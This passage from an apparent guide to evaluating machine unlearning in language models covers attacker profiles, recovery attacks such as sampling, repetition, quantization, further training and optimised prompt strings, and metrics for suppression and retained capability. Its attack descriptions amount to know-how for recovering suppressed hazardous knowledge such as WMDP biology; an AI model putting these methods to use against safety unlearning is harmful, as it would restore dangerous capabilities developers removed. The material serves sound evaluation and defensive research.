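ONS planned to repeat the test at several swapping rates but found that this would take too much work, so the test gives only one point on the trade-off curve. Attacks on a language model are easier to repeat, because the same program can run against every setting of an unlearning method. In 2024, ONS reported on a later test in which intruders gave their claims an average confidence of 74%, even though they knew that ONS had altered the data. ONS treats perceived disclosure as a separate problem, because even a false claim can damage public trust.

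### Three entries for an unlearning test

The form below reduces Elliot and Dale's 11 headings to the three that most directly determine which attacks are possible. It follows their division between opportunity and means, and splits means into knowledge and resources, though no source prescribes this form for unlearning.

| Entry | Weaker attacker | Intermediate | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
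| Access | Asks questions and reads the answers | Also sees the probabilities the model gives to possible answers | Has the weights |
| Prior knowledge | Ordinary data unrelated to the target | Related facts | Fragments of the forget set |
| Budget | A few questions | Thousands of questions, or a little further training | Long training runs and expert time |

An attacker who sees only the model's answers can rephrase a question, translate it, approach the subject indirectly or ask many times. One who also sees the model's probabilities can check whether it still favours the right answer when it doesn't give it. An attacker with the weights can train the model further, store it at lower precision and inspect its internal activations.

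*Prior knowledge* includes how the developer did the unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, applied NPO to hazardous biology in multiple-choice format and RMU to the same subject in running text. They then trained each model further on harmless biology in both formats. The lost knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Agencies keep such details secret where they can. In 2023, ONS declined to say exactly which census records it considered risky or how it chose the households to swap, because this might help intruders. A researcher who publishes an unlearning method can't keep it secret, so the evaluator should assume that the attacker has read the paper.

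The *budget* should include the number of questions, training examples, hours of computing and hours of a person's time available to the attacker. Elliot and Dale's question about other routes to the goal helps set an upper limit. Someone who could find a fact in a library in an afternoon won't spend a month extracting it from a model. An attacker who already has the whole forget set has little reason to recover it, although one who has only the first chapter of a novel may well want the rest.

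Suppose a developer is testing a model after removing its knowledge of hazardous biology. The completed form might describe the attacker like this: "Has the weights; has general biology textbooks but none of the test questions; knows the unlearning method; can train on 500 examples and use one graphics processor for a day." A reader can dispute any of these entries and suggest a more realistic one, which is much harder to do with a statement that the model is "robust to attack".

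### Behind an interface or on someone else's computer

A company that offers its model only through an interface can see every question. It can limit the number of questions, withhold output probabilities, close accounts and replace the model if someone finds a leak. Once it publishes the weights, it loses all these controls. Anybody can copy the model, train it further and attack it for years, using methods invented after its release.

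Data protection guidance makes the same distinction. The ICO calls for very robust anonymisation before public release, because a publisher can rarely retract the data or control what people do with them. Release to a defined group under contract may raise fewer difficulties. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for microdata produced from social survey data* recommends only minimal protection when researchers work in a secure setting, and otherwise advises analysts to start with the most likely intruder scenarios.

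When the form of access changes, the evaluator has to repeat the assessment. Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *End User Licence to Open Government Data?*, did this for two British social surveys that researchers could use only under licence. To assess the risk of open release, they simulated an intruder who combines information from several sources. A company that plans to publish the weights of a model it has so far kept behind an interface also needs a new assessment, because its old suppression scores are weak evidence of how well the suppression would withstand an attacker who has the weights.

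Some arrangements fall between the two. A company may let customers train its model on their own data without downloading it, which gives them one of the main abilities of someone who has the weights. Weights can also leak, so a developer that relies on the interface should say whether its attacker model includes theft. Elliot and Dale's list of opportunities includes it.

### One curve for each attacker

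Each completed form gives a separate curve on the plot. The evaluator runs the unlearning method at every strength setting, attacks each resulting model and plots suppression after the attack. Retained capability doesn't depend on the attacker, because it is measured on the model that ordinary users get. All the points for one setting therefore lie at the same height, with the most successful attacker's point furthest to the left. Joining the leftmost points gives the worst-case curve, which Duncan and colleagues recommend using for snoopers.

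A tactic can stop working when the setting changes, as it did for the snoopers whose curves crossed, so an evaluator should let each attacker use the best tactic available in each setting. An attacker with the weights can also query the model, so with the same knowledge and at least the same budget, they can't do worse than an attacker who has only the interface. If they do worse in the results, the evaluator has missed an attack and should credit them with the one that worked through the interface.

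The worst-case curve still covers only the attacks that somebody ran. A new attack can move the curve to the left but never to the right, so a method that withstood three attacks isn't necessarily more robust than one that failed the tenth attack run against it.

### When the attacker changes the verdict

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three language models, using real-world facts and the Harry Potter books. They tried to recover the forgotten knowledge in three ways. *Sampling* draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of taking the most likely word each time as is usual. *Repetition* repeats the key words of the question. *Quantization* stores the weights at lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning made. The recovery rate is the share of forgotten questions that the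 model answers correctly again, and robustness is 1 minus the highest recovery rate.

Their results for direct questions to Qwen3-32B, the largest of the three models, show how much the choice of attack matters:

| Method | Sampling | Repetition | Quantization | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82.6% | 95.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| NPO | 39.0% | 34.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that training on the forget set would cause) | 32.5% | 29.9% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
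| PALU (makes the model uncertain about the first words of an answer) | 30.3% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 30.3% |
| RMU | 33.7% | 28.9% | 17.9% | 33.7% |
| Attention shifting (weakens attention to key words in the forget set) | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |

Sampling recovers nine-tenths of what attention shifting suppressed, and an attacker can do it with ordinary questions if the interface allows random answers. An evaluator who tried only repetition and quantization would miss this and call the method perfect. For NPO, the highest recovery rate is 39.0% for an attacker who can only ask questions, but one who has the weights can recover 86.9% by quantizing them. A company that quantizes its own model to save money might also unintentionally restore what was suppressed.

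Qian and colleagues also varied prior knowledge by asking indirect questions that depend on related facts. After the model had unlearned a man's citizenship, for example, they asked which continent he had been a citizen of. Recovery rates were higher on such questions for most methods. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, sampling recovered 42.4% of the direct questions and 56.3% of the indirect ones. Some of the difference may come from guessing, because there are far fewer continents than countries and the man's name, Louis Joseph, sounds European.

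The recovery rate alone doesn't measure how much a model still reveals, because it covers only the questions the model had stopped answering. If one method suppresses the answers to 10 of 100 questions and an attack recovers nine, the recovery rate is 90%. If another method suppresses 90 and the attack recovers 81, the rate is the same, but the model still withholds nine answers instead of one. For the plot, the evaluator should use the score on the whole forget set after the attack. Retained capability also matters. On Llama, PALU had a robustness of 87.1%, but the model kept only about half of its original score on a reasoning test.

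### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

The attackers so far tried to recover the knowledge. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines a test for a different aim of unlearning, to undo the effect of the training data altogether. The test comes from cryptography, where a good cipher makes it impossible to tell which of two messages someone encrypted.

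The attacker in this game gets either the unlearned model or a retrained reference and has to say which it is. The attacker also has the original model, all the training data, the forget set, and both the training and the unlearning procedures. The method passes if no attacker with realistic computing resources can do more than negligibly better than random guessing, which is right half the time. In the white-box version the attacker sees the weights, and in the black-box version only the outputs.

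Four published methods failed on small image classifiers. Brimhall and colleagues told the models apart with two scores, one based on whether an image seems to have been in the training set and one on how far the models' output probabilities differ. They also point out that some methods promise protection against an attacker who has the weights, but researchers have usually tested them with attacks that use only the outputs.

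This test detects models that forgot too much as well as those that forgot too little. On MUSE's news task, for instance, anyone could immediately distinguish the model ruined by gradient ascent from the retrained reference. The test is therefore good for data deletion requests, but it is too strict for a developer who only wants to keep a weapons protocol from users, because an unlearned model might be distinguishable through some harmless quirk even if it contains none of the protocol. Brimhall and colleagues also show that using differential privacy to pass the black-box version leaves the model no more useful than an untrained one.

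### Attacks that teach the answers

An attack can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng and colleagues argue that an attack that trains the model further may teach it the forgotten knowledge again. When a model answers forgotten questions after such training, evaluators usually conclude that the knowledge was still there.

They tested this with Phi-1.5, a language model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, so it couldn't have learned about TOFU's fictitious authors. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Each question was about an invented person, so learning about some should not have helped with the rest, but accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. The model had presumably picked up patterns in how the questions were written, or simply got better at multiple choice.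 The same gain in an unlearned model would look like recovered knowledge.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. In one published attack, an automated search looks for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model answer forgotten questions when placed in front of them. With the string, the model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 biology questions from WMDP correctly. By their estimate, getting that many four-way choices right takes roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits of information, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The string could therefore in principle contain the answers, but the search used fewer than ten questions, so there was little opportunity for the answers to the other 1,290 to get into the string.

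Another experiment partly addresses this doubt. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to search for a string that worked on this model. When they gave the string to the ordinary Llama, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. However, the ordinary Llama already scored well above chance, so the string may have helped it use what it already knew. The Phi-1.5 result is more convincing because that model had never seen the authors.

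The prompt attack also shows why the access entry matters. It searches for prompts that make the unlearned model's internal activations resemble those of the original model, so the attacker needs a copy of the original. Anyone with that copy could get the suppressed information by asking the original model directly. The attack may be a useful diagnostic for the developer, but it doesn't represent a plausible outside attacker.

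The objection doesn't apply equally to every attack. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% on hazardous biology questions before unlearning with RMU, 29.9% afterward, and 62.4% after further training on five harmless examples. Five examples can hardly teach that much biology, and Feng and colleagues treat the result as a sign of weak unlearning. Sampling and quantization add no facts, though repeated sampling gives the model more chances to guess correctly.

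Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an *injection budget*, a limit on how much information the attack may add. They also ask for results in several answer formats, because their prompt attack scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Finally, they suggest using memorisation tests as a strict standard of evidence. If a model still reproduces a passage from a much shorter prompt, unlearning has failed, but a negative result is inconclusive.

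### Running the attack on a control

An injection budget limits the problem but doesn't measure it. The evaluator can measure it by running the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge and seeing how much that model improves. Any improvement must have come from the attack or from guessing. Feng and colleagues' experiment with Phi-1.5 does essentially this, although it isn't one of their three recommendations. The ICO applies a related principle to personal data, where a correct educated guess about someone's identity doesn't count as a disclosure.

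Here is an invented example with four-way multiple-choice questions:

| | Before the attack | After the attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 26% | 55% | 29 points |
| Control | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| Excess recovery | | | 4 points |

Only about 4 of the 29 points gained under the attack are evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because the control model also gained 25 points and had no forgotten knowledge to restore. Without the control, the evaluator would report all 29 points as restored knowledge. If the control had risen only from 25% to 30%, the excess would be 24 points, and most of the gain would be evidence that the knowledge survived.

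Even the 4 points may be due to chance, because with 1,000 questions, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of the excess is about 3 points. The evaluator needs several thousand questions to say much about a difference this small. It usually helps to ask both models the same questions and compare their answers question by question, and to repeat the attack with different random seeds.

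The control should match the unlearned model in size, training and general ability, because a weaker model learns less from the same attack and makes the excess look larger. TOFU and MUSE already provide a control, the retrained reference. For WMDP, the evaluator needs a substitute, such as a similar model whose developer filtered out the hazardous text before training, and should say how it differs. Comparing the two models at several budgets also helps, because a model that kept traces of the knowledge may relearn it from 20 examples while the control needs 200, and a single test with 500 examples would miss that difference.

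The control shows whether unlearning failed, but not whether the model is safe. In the example, someone with the attacker's data and budget still ends up with a model that answers 55% of the questions. A developer complying with a deletion request can reasonably cite the 4-point excess over the control, but one trying to keep hazardous knowledge from users has to worry about the 55%, wherever the answers came from. The evaluator should therefore report both the score after the attack and the excess over the control, next to the completed form for that attacker.

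## Measuring suppression

Every test in the previous section produces answers that the evaluator has to score. The same model can look thoroughly suppressed or barely changed depending on the scoring method, so the choice of measure needs as much care as the choice of attacker.

### Five common measures

In the formulas below, p is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. A high score always means that the model still shows the knowledge, so suppression is a fall in the score.

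| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Questions on which the right option gets the highest p ÷ all questions | A model that prefers the right option on 30 of 100 four-way questions scores 0.30, just above guessing. |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Longest run of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that the answer shares with the correct one ÷ words in the correct one | An answer that has five words of a six-word correct answer in the right order scores 0.83. |
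| Extraction strength | 1 − k/n, where n is the length of the correct text in tokens and k is the fewest opening tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly | A model that finishes a 20-token address after seeing the first five tokens scores 0.75. |
| Truth ratio | p(right answer) ÷ [p(right answer) + p(wrong answer)] | A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.03 and a similar wrong one 0.01 scores 0.75. |
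| Membership inference | Probability that a random forget-set text looks more familiar to the model than a random unseen text | If the forget-set text looks more familiar in 80 of 100 such pairs, the score is 0.80, and guessing would give 0.50. |

The truth ratio here follows Dorna and colleagues, who changed TOFU's original formula so that a higher value always indicates more knowledge. For membership inference, the simplest measure of a model's familiarity with a text is the average log-probability of the text's tokens. A variant, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, because a text that the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

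Word overlap is easy to compute but often misjudges whether an answer is correct. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The false answer "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83, while the true answer "Paris is the capital of France" scores 0.5. The paper instead uses a second language model to judge whether each response is right, given the question and the correct answer. Six people checked 360 of these judgments and largely agreed with them, although they saw each judgment before giving their own, which may have swayed them. Changing the judge's instructions or using a newer judge moved the scores by at most one percentage point.

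### Testing the measures

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 60 copies of a small language model on TOFU's fictitious authors and gave only 30 of them the facts to be forgotten. A measure might distinguish the two groups by the format of their training text, so they varied the format within each group. The 30 models with the knowledge learned it from the original questions and answers, from paraphrases or from biographies. The other 30 learned about the remaining authors, either alone or together with wrong answers to the original questions or biographies of celebrities. They trained each of the three versions in each group at five learning rates and two training lengths.

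A measure is *faithful* if it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. Its faithfulness score is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher on the measure than a randomly chosen model without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

None of the 60 models had been through unlearning, however, so a measure could separate them perfectly and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. Dorna and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on a pool of roughly 400 unlearned models. For each measure, they kept only the models that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness and that the measure classed as having forgotten.

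The first test quantizes the weights to 4-bit precision. Quantization adds no information, so if the score jumps afterwards, the knowledge was probably there all along. The robustness score is the measure's value before quantization divided by its value after, capped at 1. The second test trains both the unlearned model and a retrained reference model on the forget set for one pass. Robustness is then the reference's rise divided by the unlearned model's rise, also capped at 1. If the reference rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model by 0.4, the measure gets 0.5. The larger rise suggests that the unlearned model had retained some of the material.

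The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness by harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization (share of tokens predicted correctly, given the correct text so far) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
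| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference by average log-probability | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength ranked first among the 12 metrics, perhaps because it gives the model part of the answer, which can elicit memorized text that the question alone no longer does. Membership inference distinguished trained from untrained models very well, but many models that it classed as having forgotten the text showed signs of familiarity with it again after quantization. Multiple-choice accuracy was not among the metrics compared.

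These results come from one dataset and a model with one billion parameters, and some of them changed considerably in a replication. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same procedure to a model with seven billion parameters that answers questions about images. It tested 13 measures but not extraction strength. Two word-overlap measures had the highest overall scores, BLEU at 0.95 and ROUGE-L at 0.92. ROUGE-L scored 0.96 for relearning, twice ROUGE's score in the text-only study. Membership inference by average log-probability also scored higher, at 0.99 for quantization (up from 0.48) and 0.70 for relearning (up from 0.57).

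Chen and colleagues caution that word-overlap scores may depend on how closely the wording of the generated answers matches that of the reference answers. In their data, classification accuracy had a robustness of 0.95 but a faithfulness of only 0.60, slightly above chance. High robustness means little without faithfulness, because a measure that barely changes with a model's knowledge will also barely change when that knowledge returns.

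The two studies don't support one ranking of measures for every model and dataset. Extraction strength is a good default when the forget set consists of specific text. An evaluator working with a new type of model or data should repeat the faithfulness test, even if only with five models on each side. As with retrained references, this is feasible for TOFU but usually not for WMDP. A hazardous capability also has no single correct wording, so extraction strength is less suitable and the evaluator has to rely on questions.

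### Multiple choice or open answers

Most papers that use WMDP report only how often the model picks the right option. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) asked the questions as multiple choice and also had the models write their own answers. They applied 12 unlearning methods to a Llama model with eight billion parameters, using biosecurity text as the forget set. For the written answers, a separate model checked whether the correct answer followed from the unlearned model's response. They put two worked examples before each question so that fewer answers would fail because of format alone.

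NPO and RMU had similar multiple-choice accuracies, 0.28 and 0.27, both close to guessing. On open answers, the original model scored 0.70, RMU 0.16 and NPO 0.02. The RMU model still wrote the correct answer to about one question in six, although its multiple-choice score suggested that it had retained almost none of this knowledge.

NPO's lower score is not clearly better. In one example, the model answered a question about RNA viruses by repeating the string "@nate". Fan and colleagues also looked at the models' raw scores for the letters A to D. NPO had pushed all four down to similar levels, whereas RMU had stayed closer to the original model and mainly changed their order. A model that writes gibberish will fail any open question, even if it retains the relevant knowledge. An evaluator who reports open answers should therefore also report how many were coherent. To check this, Dorna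 and colleagues run an automatic gibberish detector on answers to forget-set questions.

The formats can also disagree in the other direction. In Feng and colleagues' prompt attack on WMDP, the model did far better when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters than when it had to write the answer out. Neither format reliably reveals more knowledge than the other, so it is best to report both.

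### Asking the same question many ways

Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. They wrote 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, and had three language models produce 15 paraphrases of each. They asked every paraphrase both on its own and after three solved questions on other topics, which encourage the model to answer. For one model unlearned with RMU, this method raised measured accuracy on the forget set by 43 percentage points compared with asking each question once.

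They repeated the test on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, with nine paraphrases per question:

| Model | One version of each question | Any of the versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 78.6% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 22.1% |
| NPO | 24.4% | 50.4% |

An evaluator who asked each question once would conclude that gradient difference had removed everything. Paraphrases alone recovered 11.5% of the answers and paraphrases with solved examples recovered 12.4%, but together they recovered 22.1%, so the two must have worked mostly on different questions. Because the result depends on how many versions of each question the evaluator tries, a report should state that number. Each added version may recover less than the last. On the historical questions, adding fill-in-the-blank versions and hints raised accuracy by at most one point for any method.

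Scoring the worst case across paraphrases also gives a model more chances to guess. A model that guesses independently on a four-way question is right 25% of the time, but has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With yes/no questions, of which TOFU has many, success is almost certain. Real models tend to repeat their guesses, so the effect is smaller in practice, but how much smaller has to be measured. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for names, dates and places that are hard to guess. Another solution is to test a retrained reference on the same paraphrases and measure how often it succeeds.

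### Setting zero and one

Raw scores from different measures don't share a scale, so the evaluator has to convert them before plotting, with the original model at 0 and the target at 1. If m₀ is the original model's score, m₁ is the score to aim for and m is the unlearned model's score, then

suppression = (m₀ − m)/(m₀ − m₁).

The target should be the score of the retrained reference model, if there is one. Otherwise, it should be the score expected from chance, which is 25% for four-way questions and close to zero for open questions with hard-to-guess answers. By this formula, RMU's score of 0.16 on open answers gives a suppression of (0.70 − 0.16)/0.70 = 0.77, while its multiple-choice score gives a value close to 1.

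Chance is a less reliable target for membership inference. A score of 0.50 is the right target only if the forget-set texts and the unseen texts are equally easy to predict, which is hard to arrange. If the forget set contains simpler prose, even a model that was never trained on it will predict it more easily. Dorna and colleagues note that benchmarks such as MUSE often calibrate against the retrained reference's score for this reason.

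The evaluator has to measure m₀ and m₁ in the same way as m, with the same question format, judge, paraphrases and attack. In the RWKU results above, the worst case raised the original model's score as well as the unlearned models' scores. Gradient difference has a suppression of (78.6 − 22.1)/78.6 = 0.72 if both scores come from the worst case and chance is taken as zero. Using the original model's single-question score instead would wrongly give 0.64.

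The formula becomes unstable when m₀ and m₁ are close together. If the original model scores 40% and the retrained reference 35%, a two-point error in m changes suppression by 0.4. Such a test provides little information about unlearning, so the evaluator should look for questions on which the forget set made a bigger difference.

### When suppression goes too far

The first section capped the rescaled scores at 1, so gradient difference and plain gradient ascent had the same suppression score on MUSE's news task. Without the cap, gradient difference scores 1.07, close to the retrained reference. Gradient ascent scores 2.07, which is about as far above the reference as the original model was below it.

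If the aim is privacy, suppressing a person's records past the target is an error. A model that was never trained on the records assigns them about the same probability as similar text. A model that has over-forgotten them assigns them a much lower probability, so an attacker who can see the probabilities can identify which records someone asked to delete.

Dorna and colleagues measured this on TOFU. They combined four measures into a forgetting score, on which the original model scores 0.00 and the retrained reference 0.31. A separate privacy score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely a model matches the reference under membership inference. Gradient difference scored 0.97 on forgetting but only 0.003 on privacy. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.32 on forgetting, almost the same as the reference, and 0.63 on privacy. An evaluator who looked only at forgetting would have preferred gradient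 difference by a wide margin.

Dorna and colleagues conclude that unlearning should stop once the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. This point is hard to identify in practice because a developer who needs unlearning usually has no model retrained without the data to compare against. Dorna and colleagues left the privacy scores out of their own tuning for this reason. A developer could instead compare the forget set with similar text the model has never seen and stop when the two look equally familiar, but the comparison becomes less reliable the more the texts differ.

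A developer who wants to keep a hazardous weapons protocol from users can accept a model that knows less about it than one that never saw the relevant papers, as long as the retained capability holds up. Multiple choice is an exception. A model that gets only 5% of four-way questions right is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably still distinguishes the right answers and avoids them. An attacker could improve their odds by discarding the option it picks.

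It is better to report suppression without capping it at 1 and to state the aim next to it. For a deletion request, a score of 1.5 is as far from the target as a score of 0.5, but for hazardous knowledge tested with open-ended questions, any score above 1 can count as a success.

### The worst-protected items

An average over the forget set can hide a complete failure on one item. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the phone numbers of 50 people. The evaluator asks for each number 100 times and counts how often the model gives it correctly:

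| | Original | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all 50 people | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Median person | 90% | 2% | 0% |
| Worst-protected person | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Both methods have a suppression of 0.98, and Method B looks better by the median. But under Method B, 49 numbers never appear and one appears every time, so the person whose number it is has no protection.

Statistical agencies look at individual records for the same reason. In the housing survey, the matching test targeted the most unusual households. In the teacher survey, noise that protected the highest earner could not protect the lowest.

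There is some evidence that unlearning protects items unevenly. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) estimated how easily an attacker could tell whether each picture had been in an image classifier's training data. They trained 500 classifiers on random halves of the data to compare results with and without each picture. After unlearning, most of the removed pictures were harder to detect, but a small share were easier to detect. This was more common among pictures that had been relatively hard to detect before unlearning. Gu and colleagues suspect that the methods removed features these pictures shared with others, which made their remaining features more conspicuous. The study used small image classifiers, and language models may behave differently.

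In classifiers trained with differential privacy, all the removed pictures became safer, but some of the pictures that stayed in the training data became more exposed than the privacy guarantee allows. When the forget set contains personal data, an evaluator should therefore also test how exposed the data is for some of the people who didn't ask for deletion.

Along with the average, a report should give the score of the worst-protected item and the share of items above a stated threshold, such as those that the model reveals in at least half of its answers. None of these sources prescribes this for language models, but it takes almost no extra work because the evaluator already has a score for each item. The worst of 400 noisy scores will often look bad by chance, so the evaluator should retest the highest-scoring items with fresh samples and also put the same questions to the retrained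 reference. If the reference gives the same phone number, perhaps because the number is on a company's website elsewhere in the training data, the unlearning method didn't fail on that item, although the person may still want the number gone.

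## Measuring what capability remains

A suppression score measures only the knowledge targeted for removal. The plot's vertical axis has to represent everything else the model could do, which is more than anyone can test. Statistical agencies have a similar problem because they publish altered data files without knowing what researchers will use them for.

### Broad and specific measures

Agencies measure utility in two ways. An *analysis-specific* measure checks whether a particular analysis gives the same answer on the altered file as on the original. For example, Karr, Kohnen and colleagues (2006), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality*, fit a regression to both files and compute how far the confidence intervals for its coefficients overlap. Suppose the interval for the extra income from a year of schooling is 6% to 10% in the original file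 and 7% to 11% in the altered file. The overlap covers three-quarters of each interval, so a researcher would reach much the same conclusion from either file.

A *broad* measure compares the two files as a whole. Woo, Reiter and colleagues (2009), in *Global Measures of Data Utility for Microdata Masked for Disclosure Limitation*, put the original and altered records in one file and train a classifier to tell them apart. If pᵢ is the classifier's probability that record i is an altered one, N is the number of records and c is the share of them that are altered, the score is

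U = (1/N) · Σ(pᵢ − c)².

With two files of equal size, U is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1/4 if it identifies every record with certainty, so a low score means high utility.

A specific measure misses whatever the chosen analysis doesn't use, and Woo and colleagues warn that focusing on one analysis can even harm others. A broad measure covers more, but they call it "broad yet blunt" because it may have little to do with any particular researcher's results.

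It also depends on the classifier. Woo and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of numbers from a distribution with many extreme values, then altered them in four ways. One of these replaced the data with draws from a normal distribution that had the same means, variances and correlation but far fewer extremes. They scored each version with a simple classifier, which used the variables, their squares and their product, and with a more detailed one that added higher powers:

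| Altered version | Simple classifier | Detailed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from a normal distribution | 0.000 | 597.0 |
| Averages over groups of three records | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| The same averages plus noise | 0.002 | 1.1 |
| Values swapped between records of similar rank | 10.0 | 18.3 |

The scores are U multiplied by the number of records (20,000), so the maximum is 5,000. The normal draws ranked as the most useful version with the simple classifier, which used only features that the draws had copied, but as by far the least useful with the detailed classifier.

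In practice the two kinds of measure often agree. Snoke, Raab and colleagues (2016), in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data*, found on two real data sets that the classifier score predicted specific measures reasonably well. They also divided the score by the value expected if the altered data came from a correct model of the original. A ratio of 1 means the data are as good as data from that process can be.

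### What an average over 57 subjects hides

Comparing a language model's output probabilities on ordinary text before and after unlearning comes closest to a broad measure of the capability that remains. Most papers that use WMDP instead report accuracy on MMLU, which is narrower than it looks. It averages 57 specific tests, and a total loss in one subject barely affects the average.

To compare subjects, the evaluator should express each score relative to the original model's and subtract what guessing would achieve. If r is the unlearned model's score, r₀ the original model's and c the score expected from chance, then

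retained capability = (r − c)/(r₀ − c).

Shkabrii and colleagues correct their MMLU scores this way. The table below applies the formula to RMU results from the paper that introduced WMDP, as reprinted in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024). All questions have four options, so c is 25%.

| MMLU subject | Original | After RMU | Simple ratio | Corrected for chance |
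|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 57 subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The model lost one point on MMLU and nearly all its virology knowledge. The simple ratio suggests that it kept half of that knowledge, but most of that half comes from correct guesses. If all subjects counted equally, the losses in these four subjects would lower the MMLU average by 0.9 points, so almost all the measured damage was in subjects close to the forget set.

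A developer who wants to remove hazardous biology might not mind losing some virology. Thaker and colleagues argue that, without a precise definition of what the model should forget, nobody can say how much related knowledge it should keep. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is a routine medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. Before running any tests, the evaluator should therefore write down which *adjacent knowledge* the model has to keep. Otherwise, the evaluator can too easily decide afterwards that whatever the model lost was hazardous.

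### Forgetting a job but not a degree

Shkabrii and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with bioS, a test in which the boundary is exact. They invented 1,024 people and gave each one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors. Each of the 64 combinations has exactly 16 people, so knowing someone's occupation reveals nothing about their major. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about both, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people while keeping their majors. The test questions used wording the model had not seen in training.

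Before unlearning, the model answered about 99% of the questions about these people's majors correctly, where guessing would give 12.5%. RMU and PINT, the method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose, both brought accuracy on occupations close to chance, but accuracy on majors was 19% after RMU and 97% after PINT. After correction for chance, the model retained 8% of the capability with RMU and 98% with PINT. RMU caused this loss even though the retain set included the majors of half of these people, and tuning RMU's settings and the layer it changes didn't close the gap.

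The likely reason is that RMU pushes the activations for all forget-set text towards the same random vector. A question about Isabelle Ashton's major contains the same name as a question about her job, so once the name leads to that vector, later layers have little information left for answering either question. PINT is only designed to make the activations uninformative about the next word of the forgotten answer, so they can still differ from person to person.

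The model is small, and the case is unusually hard because the forgotten and retained facts concern the same people. Shkabrii and colleagues also designed the test and the method that performed best on it. But the general pattern appears in *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), which finds that the closer a retained example is to the forget set in the model's internal representations, the more the model's answer to it deteriorates after unlearning.

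The amount of capability lost depends on the model as well as the method. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models in which the forget set and other knowledge overlap to different degrees. At equal forgetting, one method did about four times as much damage on adjacent text to the most entangled model as to the least entangled ones. RMU's damage showed no clear ordering by entanglement. It was also by far the smallest of the three methods tested, so RMU's failure on bioS doesn't mean that it always damages adjacent knowledge most.

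### Questions that mix both kinds of knowledge

Most benchmarks test the forget set and the retain set separately. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this kind of evaluation. Separate testing rewards any method that can identify which set a question comes from. They demonstrated this on TOFU with a simple filter that refuses to answer whenever the question or the answer contains the full name of an author to be forgotten. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and left every retained answer correct, although the model had not changed.

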